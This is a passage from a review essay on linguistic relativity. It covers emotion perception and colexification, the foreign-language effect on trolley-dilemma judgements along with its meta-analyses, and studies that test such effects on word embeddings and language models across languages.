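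*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* similarly reports little evidence from the Hadza of northern Tanzania that emotion perception is universal, and attributes the differences to cultural learning. In an experiment described in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, receiving labels as feedback did not help American adults learn three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States.

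In 2011, Disa Sauter, Olivier LeGuen and Daniel Haun tested whether people need separate words for anger and disgust to tell the two facial expressions apart. They compared German speakers with speakers of Yucatec Maya, a language spoken in Mexico that has no separate words for the two emotions. The team blended photographs of angry and disgusted faces in steps, showed participants one blend and asked them to pick it out from a pair. Both groups did better when the two faces were on opposite sides of the boundary between anger and disgust than when they were on the same side.

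Speakers who lack separate words for two emotions may still be able to express the difference. *Human Non-linguistic Vocal Repertoire*, which cites the Maya result, points out that people can make fine distinctions by adding modifiers to a broad term. Even so, the Maya result rules out the idea that people need a separate word for each of two emotions to perceive them as different.

The sorting and matching results are compatible because sorting faces, like rebuilding the row of toy animals in Tenejapa, has several reasonable answers, while matching a face to one seen moments earlier has only one correct answer.

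### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

Joshua Jackson and colleagues compared emotion vocabularies on a much larger scale in 2019. They used colexification, the use of one word for two concepts. *From Text to Thought* gives the example of the English "funny", which can mean humorous or odd. Languages often colexify concepts that their speakers consider similar, so the team treated frequent colexification as a sign that two concepts are close in meaning. Persian has a word for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for both grief and anxiety.

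The team collected such words from 2,474 languages and, for each of 20 language families, drew a network linking emotions that shared a word. An algorithm then sorted each network into clusters. *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies* repeats the comparison with a longer list of emotions. It measures the similarity between two families' clusters on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

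Adjusting for chance matters because even random groupings agree on some pairs. Suppose one family groups anger with envy and grief with regret, while another groups anger, envy and grief together and leaves regret alone. The two agree on three of the six possible pairs. Random groupings of the same sizes would also agree on three pairs on average, so the adjusted score is 0.

Jackson's team found that emotion clusters varied more between language families than colour clusters did, and that families near one another had more similar emotion clusters. Across the families, vocabularies generally separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

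*Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network* provides evidence about vocabulary. Its method uses existing dictionaries and needs no ratings from people, which the paper presents as an advantage, but the data therefore include nothing about what people feel or perceive. Russian uses one word, *ruka*, for both arm and hand, yet Russian speakers can tell the two apart. Speakers of a language with one word for grief and regret may likewise feel the two quite differently. *Discovering the structure and organization of a free Cantonese emotion-label word association* cites the colexification study as support for the idea that language shapes emotional experience, which goes beyond what dictionaries can show.

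### Pushing a man off a footbridge

Research on moral choice relies heavily on two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Both choices trade one life for five, but most people would pull the switch and few would push the man.

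Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, first gave the footbridge dilemma to 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel. Each person was randomly assigned to read it in their native language or in one they had learned later. 20% of those reading in their native language would push the man, compared with 33% of those reading in a foreign language. The gap ranged from 7.5 points for Koreans reading English to 65 points for a group of only 18 people learning Hebrew.

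A second experiment used both dilemmas with 725 native speakers of Spanish or English. When the dilemma was in their native language, 18% would push the man, compared with 44% when it was in a foreign language. The switch dilemma showed no such difference, with 81% choosing to divert the trolley in their native language and 80% in the foreign one.

Parts of the design could have exaggerated the gap or made it seem more certain than it was. In the first experiment, only the foreign-language booklets included a comprehension check, so the researchers removed people who failed it only from that group. In the second, everyone in a classroom used the same language, and the classes studied subjects as different as criminology and architecture. The statistical tests treated students as independent, which overstates the certainty if classmates tend to answer alike.

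### Could people have misunderstood the question?

Simple guessing can't explain the rise from 18% to 44%. About four-fifths of the foreign-language group would have had to guess to produce it. If the same share had guessed on the switch dilemma, the rate there would have fallen from 81% to about 56%, but it stayed at 80%.

*The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) included an everyday question about whether to take a train or a bus alongside the footbridge dilemma. Among Italian students, 87% endorsed the sensible travel option in Italian and 92% did in English or German. On the footbridge dilemma, 12.8% would push the man when asked in Italian, compared with 40% in the foreign languages. The students apparently understood ordinary questions well enough, but they could still have missed some of the force of a sentence about killing.

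### Weaker emotion or weaker rules

Costa and colleagues think a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone, which leaves people freer to consider how many lives each choice would save. Other research has found that swear words and childhood reprimands produce weaker bodily reactions in a foreign language. If this explanation is right, the weaker emotional reaction should account for the change in choices.

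Geipel and colleagues tested this with 152 Chinese students. Average distress on a seven-point scale was 5.38 in Chinese and 4.88 in English. Distress was lower in English for both dilemmas, but only the footbridge judgements changed, and the drop in distress did not statistically explain that change. Participants also found the switch dilemma slightly more distressing than the footbridge, which is hard to reconcile with any account that treats the footbridge as the emotional one. But they rated their feelings after making their judgements, so the ratings may have missed a brief reaction at the moment of choice.

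In later work, too, lower arousal in a foreign language usually failed to predict the change in decisions, according to the review *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect*. In one exception, people who used less emotional vocabulary in the foreign language also made more choices based on outcomes.

Geipel and colleagues propose that using a foreign language makes social and moral rules harder to bring to mind. Children learn rules such as "don't hit" mostly in their native language, and people retrieve memories more easily in the language in which they formed them. People know a rule against pushing others but none against pulling switches, so a foreign language should change only their judgement of the footbridge dilemma.

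They then gave 72 German speakers more dilemmas, including one about keeping the cash from a rich person's lost wallet. People found this more acceptable in English than in German. Keeping the money serves no greater good, so the result is easier to explain by weaker adherence to moral rules than by a new concern for outcomes. A dilemma about smothering a crying baby to save a group in hiding showed no significant effect, and the team suggests this is because the baby would die anyway. But the average rating rose by 0.45 points for the baby, 0.52 for the wallet and 0.51 for the footbridge, which is too similar to support a separate explanation for the baby.

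The review *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026) describes further evidence that people become less sensitive to rules when using a foreign language. They judged selfish lies as more acceptable and kind lies as less acceptable, which narrowed the gap between the two. If people are less sensitive to rules, they should also cheat more, but one set of experiments found less cheating on a dice game in a foreign language, and another found no consistent effect.

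Bodily measures also complicate the simple emotional account. *Using a Foreign Language Changes Medical Judgments of Preventative Care* describes an experiment in which using a foreign language raised skin conductance, a measure of arousal, but narrowed the difference between responses to selfish and ethical statements. The effort and stress of doing so may have drowned out the feelings that normally guide judgement.

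### Do people think harder in a foreign language?

Reading in a foreign language takes effort, so it might make people deliberate more, but the evidence from reasoning tests is inconsistent. In a subgroup of Costa and colleagues' participants, 60% of those using a foreign language solved at least one of three trick problems, compared with 47% of those using their native language. But *Why Using a Foreign Language Changes Our Choices* (Hayakawa, 2017) reviews other studies that found no improvement on such problems. In one of them, people using a foreign language were worse at noticing that Noah, not Moses, built the ark.

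The footbridge dilemma alone can't settle the matter, because a person may push the man out of greater concern for the five or weaker objection to killing. Hayakawa reports six experiments, also published as *Thinking More or Feeling Less?*, that tried to separate these motives in 1,277 people. Each person judged ten conflict dilemmas, in which a harmful act does more good than harm, and ten no-conflict dilemmas, in which it doesn't. Killing one person to save five is an example of the first kind, and killing one to spare five a mild injury is an example of the second. The answers give two scores:

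concern for outcomes = share of harms rejected without conflict − share rejected with conflict

concern about harm = share of harms rejected with conflict ÷ (1 − concern for outcomes)

A person who rejects eight of the ten no-conflict harms and five of the ten conflict harms scores 0.30 for outcomes and 0.71 for harm. In a foreign language, the outcomes score was lower by 0.25 standard deviations on average, and the harm score by 0.24. If more deliberation caused the foreign-language effect, the outcomes score should have been higher. Hayakawa concludes that people using a foreign language feel less and do not deliberate more.

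The results are strong evidence against extra deliberation but weaker evidence for reduced feeling, because careless or confused answers can lower both scores without any change in feeling. If the person in the example answered a fifth of the questions by tossing a coin, they would reject 74% of the no-conflict harms and still reject 50% of the conflict ones, so their scores would fall to 0.24 and 0.66.

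They would also not change the share of conflict harms that this person accepts. Hayakawa found no overall language difference on that standard measure (0.01 standard deviations), which means the usual foreign-language effect was missing from these experiments. Participants had to pass a reading question and translate one dilemma, so they understood at least the basics, but tired or hurried reading could still have added noise. Hayakawa suggests that mental effort lowered the outcomes score. In two of the three experiments where that score clearly fell, it fell more among less proficient speakers.

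*Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* reports that later studies with similar methods also found both kinds of concern reduced, with concern for rules falling more. This favours the explanation that rules or feelings had less influence over the explanation that people answered randomly, because random answers wouldn't be expected to affect one kind of concern more. Weaker mental imagery may play a part, since people in Hayakawa's later experiments formed less vivid mental images in a foreign language, and this partly explained their choices.

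### How large the effect is

Geipel and colleagues pooled their three studies and found a medium-sized effect of 0.52 standard deviations for the footbridge dilemma and almost none for the switch dilemma (0.11, with an interval that includes zero). Larger collections of studies show smaller average effects, partly because they include dilemmas in which nobody expects much change.

In *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021) combined 47 experiments, 38 on moral decisions and nine on risk, and found an effect in both areas. In *Decision-making depends on language*, Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues (2022) combined 91 results on moral dilemmas and risky choices. The odds of a utilitarian or unbiased choice were 1.34 times as high in a foreign language, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 1.6. If 20% of people would push the man in their native language,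 an odds ratio of 1.34 means about 25% would do so in a foreign one. The odds ratio in Costa and colleagues' second experiment was about 3.6.

Results also varied widely between studies. Del Maschio and colleagues estimate that the odds ratio in a similar new study could lie anywhere from 0.29 to 6.11. From a starting rate of 20%, that is a range from 7% to 60%. If halving and doubling the odds count as equal changes, only about 65% of similar studies would have a true effect in the expected direction. Del Maschio and colleagues expect the great majority of future studies to find the effect because most of the range lies above 1, but doubling the odds moves the ratio from 1 to 2, while halving them moves it only to 0.5.

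Their table of counts also appears to reverse the columns for Costa and colleagues' paper. It lists 32 of the 180 people in the native-language footbridge group as choosing not to push, but that 18% is the share who chose to push. If the analysis used the reversed counts, its average is too low and its estimate of the variation between studies is too high.

A standard test found no significant sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. But the analysis included only published articles, and the plot used to check for bias lacked smaller studies with null or opposite results. The average effect could therefore be inflated because unpublished studies were left out.

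The footbridge result has held up in further experiments. The same table includes five footbridge comparisons from *Our Moral Choices Are Foreign to Us* (Corey, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2017), with about 1,200 participants. The share who would push rose in all five, by 5 to 23 points, and from 27% to 43% overall. Several of these researchers also worked on the original study, so this isn't an independent replication. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a meta-analysis found a significant effect only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, and that effect was below the usual threshold for a small one.

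### Whether fluency removes the effect

If a foreign language becomes more emotional or brings rules to mind more easily with practice, the effect should shrink as people become fluent. In Costa and colleagues' second experiment, the effect was 32 points for less proficient speakers and 20 for more proficient ones. Geipel and colleagues also report that less proficient participants were more willing to push. But they gave everyone in the native-language group the maximum proficiency score, so their correlation partly reflects the difference between native and foreign languages.

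The meta-analyses disagree about whether proficiency matters. Circi and colleagues and Del Maschio and colleagues found no significant role for it, whereas *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found fewer utilitarian choices among more proficient speakers. Most studies ask people to rate their own ability, and people with the same ability may rate themselves differently, so comparing average ratings between studies could easily miss a real relationship.

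Experiments with Swedish speakers by Alexandra Dylman and Marie-France Champoux-Larsson suggest that both fluency and similarity between languages matter. In Del Maschio and colleagues' table, the share who would push was about 14% in both Swedish and English, in which participants rated their fluency 7.6 out of 10. The share rose from 13% in Swedish to 31% in French, in which they rated their fluency 4.6. It rose only from 18% in Swedish to 21% in Norwegian, which is very close to Swedish, although they rated their fluency in Norwegian 5.1. Circi and colleagues also found that similarity between the two languages influenced the size of the effect.

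### A foreign language or a particular language

The foreign-language effect depends on whether a language is foreign to the speaker, while linguistic relativity concerns differences between particular languages. If Spanish itself made people more likely to put the group first, it should do so for native speakers as well as learners. Costa and colleagues could check this because their second experiment tested both groups in both languages. The table shows the share who would push the man.

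| Native language | Reading in English | Reading in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| English | 18% | 40% |
| Spanish | 47% | 19% |

Averaged across the two groups, 32.5% were willing to push in English and 29.5% in Spanish, a difference of three points. The averages were 18.5% in a native language and 43.5% in a foreign one, a difference of 25 points. Both groups were more willing to push in a foreign language, so the effect can't come from values specific to English or Spanish.

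Readers might also assume that a story in a foreign language is about foreigners, whose lives they may value differently. Corey and colleagues tested this by stating whether the people in the dilemma were Spanish or American, and the foreign-language effect appeared either way.

The effect may not be limited to foreign languages. Michele Miozzo and colleagues studied Italians who also spoke Venetian, a regional language they had learned in childhood. Del Maschio and colleagues report that the two languages produced similar emotional responses but different choices on the footbridge dilemma. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* concludes that regional languages also weaken judgements based on rules. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose touch with rules learned at home, because many speakers use a regional language mainly at home. For that idea to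 hold, the rules would have to be tied more closely to the language of school and public life.

Which foreign language people use sometimes seems to matter. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes a Hong Kong study in which information about COVID-19 vaccines did more to increase people's intention to get vaccinated when they read it in English than in Chinese. Greater trust in the English version explained the difference. That trust may come from the prestige of English in Hong Kong, so a less prestigious foreign language might not have the same effect.

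People's backgrounds also affect their judgements, whatever language they read in. In Costa and colleagues' first experiment, none of the Koreans who read the dilemma in Korean would push the man, and only 7.5% of those who read it in English would. In the second experiment, 47% of native Spanish speakers who read it in English would push him. The samples and materials differed, but reading in the same language did not lead the two groups to the same judgement.

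## Tests of linguistic relativity run on language models

Experiments on people rarely cover more than a few languages, and researchers cannot change a speaker's grammar to test its effect. Some have therefore turned to language models and static word embeddings, which can cover dozens of languages. But the results may describe what people write or what a model has learned rather than how speakers think.

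### Keys and bridges in Wikipedia

If grammatical gender makes Spanish speakers think of keys as feminine, they should write about keys in more feminine terms. Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, looked for this pattern in Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Spanish, Russian and Hebrew but not German.

The words around a noun often show its gender. In *la llave bonita* ("the pretty key"), both the article and the adjective are feminine. Kann removed these clues by reducing words to their dictionary forms, which turns the phrase into *el llave bonito*. Kann then trained embeddings on the original and reduced texts and tested whether a classifier could tell an inanimate noun's gender from its embedding.

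The classifier did up to 30 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender when it used the original text, but it did not do significantly better in any language when it used the reduced text. Without the grammatical clues, the words around a noun apparently carry little information about its gender.

The result of a second analysis is less clear. Kann looked for a single direction in the embeddings that separates masculine from feminine nouns. When the text kept its original nouns but reduced everything else, nouns' positions along that direction correlated with their true gender at 0.42 in Russian and 0.33 in Slovak. The paper reports neither correlation as significant, but 0.42 is normally significant with more than about 25 nouns, and Kann's list had over 200, half of them used for testing.

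Williams, Cotterell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns*, got a different result using the same encyclopaedia. They measured how much knowing a noun's gender reduces uncertainty about the adjective that describes it (mutual information). They also used dictionary forms, and found a significant link between gender and adjectives in all six languages they tested, including German. As a check, they looked for a link between a noun's gender and its case or number and found none, as expected. They did not examine whether the adjectives fit gender stereotypes.

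### How a noun's meaning can mislead

Nouns with similar meanings may share both a gender and typical adjectives. Suppose a language has equal numbers of tools and flowers, with 80% of the tools masculine and 80% of the flowers feminine. Writers call tools "heavy" half the time and flowers "heavy" a tenth of the time, whatever their gender. Writers then call masculine nouns "heavy" 42% of the time and feminine nouns 18%, even though changing a tool's gender would not change how often they call it "heavy".

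Stańczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, estimated which adjectives each gender would attract if the mix of meanings stayed the same:

adjective's share for a gender = sum over nouns of (adjective's share given that noun's meaning and the gender × noun's share of all nouns)

In the example, this gives 30% for both genders. In German, Spanish, Hebrew, Polish and Portuguese, the adjustment reduced the mutual information from between 0.24 and 0.55 bits to below 0.001 bits. The remaining link is so small that it hardly matters. The abstract calls it insignificant, although the paper's own test did distinguish it from the result with random gender labels.

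However, the adjustment may remove too much. One of the team's two measures of meaning had a correlation of only 0.09 with people's judgements of similarity in Polish. Such a poor measure shouldn't explain much, yet the link with gender practically vanished there too. Each noun has its own vector, so the method may attribute to the vector differences that gender helped to cause.

All three studies examine texts, and they weaken the claim that grammatical gender affects how people describe objects in writing. However, encyclopaedias rarely use adjectives like "elegant" to describe bridges. Participants in the original experiment gave the first adjectives that came to mind, and they did so in English.

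### Causes and effects in Chinese and English

In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models pick up a language's habits of reasoning. They wrote 400 chains of cause and effect in matching English and Chinese, such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and asked models for the final result. They also wrote each chain in reverse, from effect to cause. According to the team, Chinese usually puts the cause first while English commonly uses both orders, so the reversed version should be harder in Chinese.

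The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | English, cause first | English, effect first | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, effect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 91.0% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 76.8% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 93.2% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 96.8% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 92.8% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.5% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 96.2% |
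| Mistral 7B | 95.8% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.0% | 53.2% | 49.8% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.0% | 63.8% | 56.8% | 61.8% |

The smallest Qwen model, which the team studied most closely, fits the prediction well, and Mistral fits it less closely. The other six models did slightly better on the reversed Chinese chains. The team says its conclusion holds for larger models, based on how much attention those models give to each part of the sentence, but the accuracy figures don't support that conclusion for reasoning. The smallest Qwen model seems to have had trouble with an unusual sentence pattern that larger models in the same family could handle.

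The team also didn't count how often reversed sentences occur in the training text, so the proposed cause is a guess. When the small model answered correctly in both languages, its internal representations were very similar by the final layers. The experiment tested only models, so it doesn't show whether Chinese speakers find the reversed chains harder.

### Basic concepts in 81 languages

A word and its translation can refer to the same thing but have different neighbours in meaning. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared such relations among 196 basic concepts in 81 languages, using word vectors from two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R-large. For each language, they ranked all 19,110 pairs of concepts by similarity. They then compared the rankings:

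dissimilarity = 1 − rank correlation between the two languages' rankings

A score of 0 means the same order, and 1 means no relationship. Sociocultural concepts scored 0.874 in mBERT and 0.922 in XLM-R-large, while concepts of nature and motion scored 0.924 and 0.977. The order was therefore slightly more similar across languages for sociocultural concepts. The underlying correlations were low for both groups, at 0.13 and 0.08 for sociocultural concepts and 0.08 and 0.02 for nature and motion.

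The direction of the difference held when the team sorted the concepts differently. In a check on mBERT with groups of equal size, it held in about 90% of samples. But "sociocultural" here mostly means colours, numerals, time, tools, actions and properties such as "long" and "sharp", while kinship terms are in another group. Numbers have a clear internal structure in any language, which may explain some of the agreement. The result provides little evidence about concepts such as honour or duty.

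More closely related languages had more similar rankings in all four groups of concepts. Wang, Qin and Liu connect this with the languages' shared history, but the tokenizer could also contribute. They measured relatedness by how similar the languages' basic words are in form. Dutch and Afrikaans spell many words alike, so a shared tokenizer gives those words the same tokens and the model starts from the same vectors. The team also gave the models single words without context, which makes them more likely to confuse false friends. An XLM-R model apparently confused the German *Gift* ("poison") with the English "gift".

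This is evidence about models and, indirectly, about the texts they learned from. The team predicts that people's similarity judgements will show the same contrast, but has not yet tested this.

### What a foreign-language effect in models would predict

People are often more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. Agarwal and colleagues ask outright whether language models show such an effect. The closest thing a model has to a native language is the one with the most training text, usually English. If models behaved like bilingual people, we would expect the following:

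- Verdicts shift the same way in every weaker language, towards saving more lives or relaxing moral rules.
- The shift grows as the model's competence in the language falls.
- The shift appears in the footbridge dilemma but hardly at all in the switch dilemma.
- A model whose strongest language is Chinese shows the effect in English.

### How the published results compare

A few results do show a shift in one direction. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested were more lenient in Chinese than in English, which could mean that moral rules influenced them less in Chinese. But a single language pair can't show what happens generally in languages that models handle less well. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), models played 4,320 negotiation games against each other, and in one type of game they traded more in every Indian language tested than in English, though trading more isn't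 a moral judgement.

Other results show no common direction. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-4 resolve four dilemmas without guidance. On one, its verdict in most other languages was the opposite of its English verdict, but the other three didn't show this pattern. On a dilemma about stealing a drug, GPT-4 answered consistently within each of six languages, but in Hindi its most common answer came up only half the time. It was also worse at applying a stated policy in Hindi than in any other language, so its inconsistency there looks more like uncertainty than a new concern for outcomes.

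The Hindi results in *One Model, Many Morals* also go against the prediction, since Hindi was the only one of the six languages in which explanations relied most on duty. In Powdthavee's experiment, how much the languages differed depended on the scenario. Two ambiguous versions of a dilemma about favouring relatives over better candidates produced nearly identical ratings in all nine languages, with standard deviations below 0.05 on a five-point scale.

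Models answer moral questions less accurately in their weaker languages, but there is little sign that accuracy falls more on questions about rules than on questions about outcomes. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) tested five models on moral questions with known answers. On one set, accuracy ranged from 86% to 96% in English and from 54% to 87% in Vietnamese. On another, accuracy followed similar trends for questions about virtue, duty and consequences. If a weaker language mainly loosened moral rules, accuracy should have fallen most on the questions about duty.

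The footbridge prediction remains largely untested. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude 12 scenarios that 1,675 Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies, some in Persian and others in a second language. Both models refused to push the man, but chose the switch when the question offered it. The study compares each model's answers with people's, not with its own answers in another language. The human data are also a reason for caution because they don't show the usual foreign-language effect, with 37% of people willing to push the man in Persian and 35% in English.

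Baidu's Ernie is the best available test of the last prediction. If Chinese is its strongest language, it should be more lenient in English under the human pattern, but it was far more lenient when instructed to reason in Chinese. However, its training mix isn't public, and it often didn't reason in English when instructed to.

A better test would give one model the footbridge and switch dilemmas in about 20 languages, with the languages ranked by how well the model answers factual questions about the stories. Random answers would push the results for both dilemmas towards 50%. A foreign-language effect would make the model more likely to choose pushing the man without changing its answer about the switch.

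### Where the comparison with bilingual people breaks down

The main explanations of the human effect involve emotions and rules that people learn in childhood, mostly in their native language. Models usually learn many languages at once from mixed text, so they have no equivalent of a childhood home language. Khandelwal and colleagues cite evidence that the human effect may shrink with greater proficiency and with greater immersion in the foreign culture. People can be proficient without being immersed, like a student in Seoul who reads English well but has never lived among English speakers. For a model, additional English text tends to increase both proficiency and immersion.

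The effects of language and content are hard to separate in language models because a model learns about a culture largely from text, so it learns the language and the culture's norms together. People also learn about a culture from family, work and daily life, so researchers can compare people who share a language but live in different societies.

Even so, a model doesn't necessarily reproduce the differences between cultures. In *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's civic and moral judgements in several languages with large surveys of people. The model's judgements varied by language, but this variation did not preserve the cultural diversity in the surveys.

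A tokenizer splits text statistically, which has no real equivalent in people. Spanish grammar requires speakers to choose between *el* and *la*, but developers can replace a tokenizer without changing Spanish. If a new tokenizer changed a model's moral verdicts, that would matter to its users, but it wouldn't support linguistic relativity.

### Experiments that are possible only with models

Researchers can retrain a model with one factor changed, which they can't do with a person. Kann did this on a small scale by training embeddings on the same text with and without gender clues. Mukherjee and colleagues went further by training matched bilingual models, but adding a language also adds new content. Training one model on English text and another on its Chinese translation would keep the content nearly the same.

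Researchers could also train one model on English first and Chinese later, and another in the reverse order. If each became more willing to push the man when using its second language, late learning would be a likely cause, since neither model has childhood or home experiences that could explain the difference.

Researchers could also give every inanimate noun in an English corpus a random gender, with matching articles and adjective endings, and train several models on different assignments. The meaning of "bridge" then couldn't explain why some models described bridges differently from others. If models that learned "bridge" as feminine called bridges elegant more often than the other models did, patterns in text would be enough to produce the effect. A similar result in German speakers would then not, by itself, show that they think of bridges as feminine.
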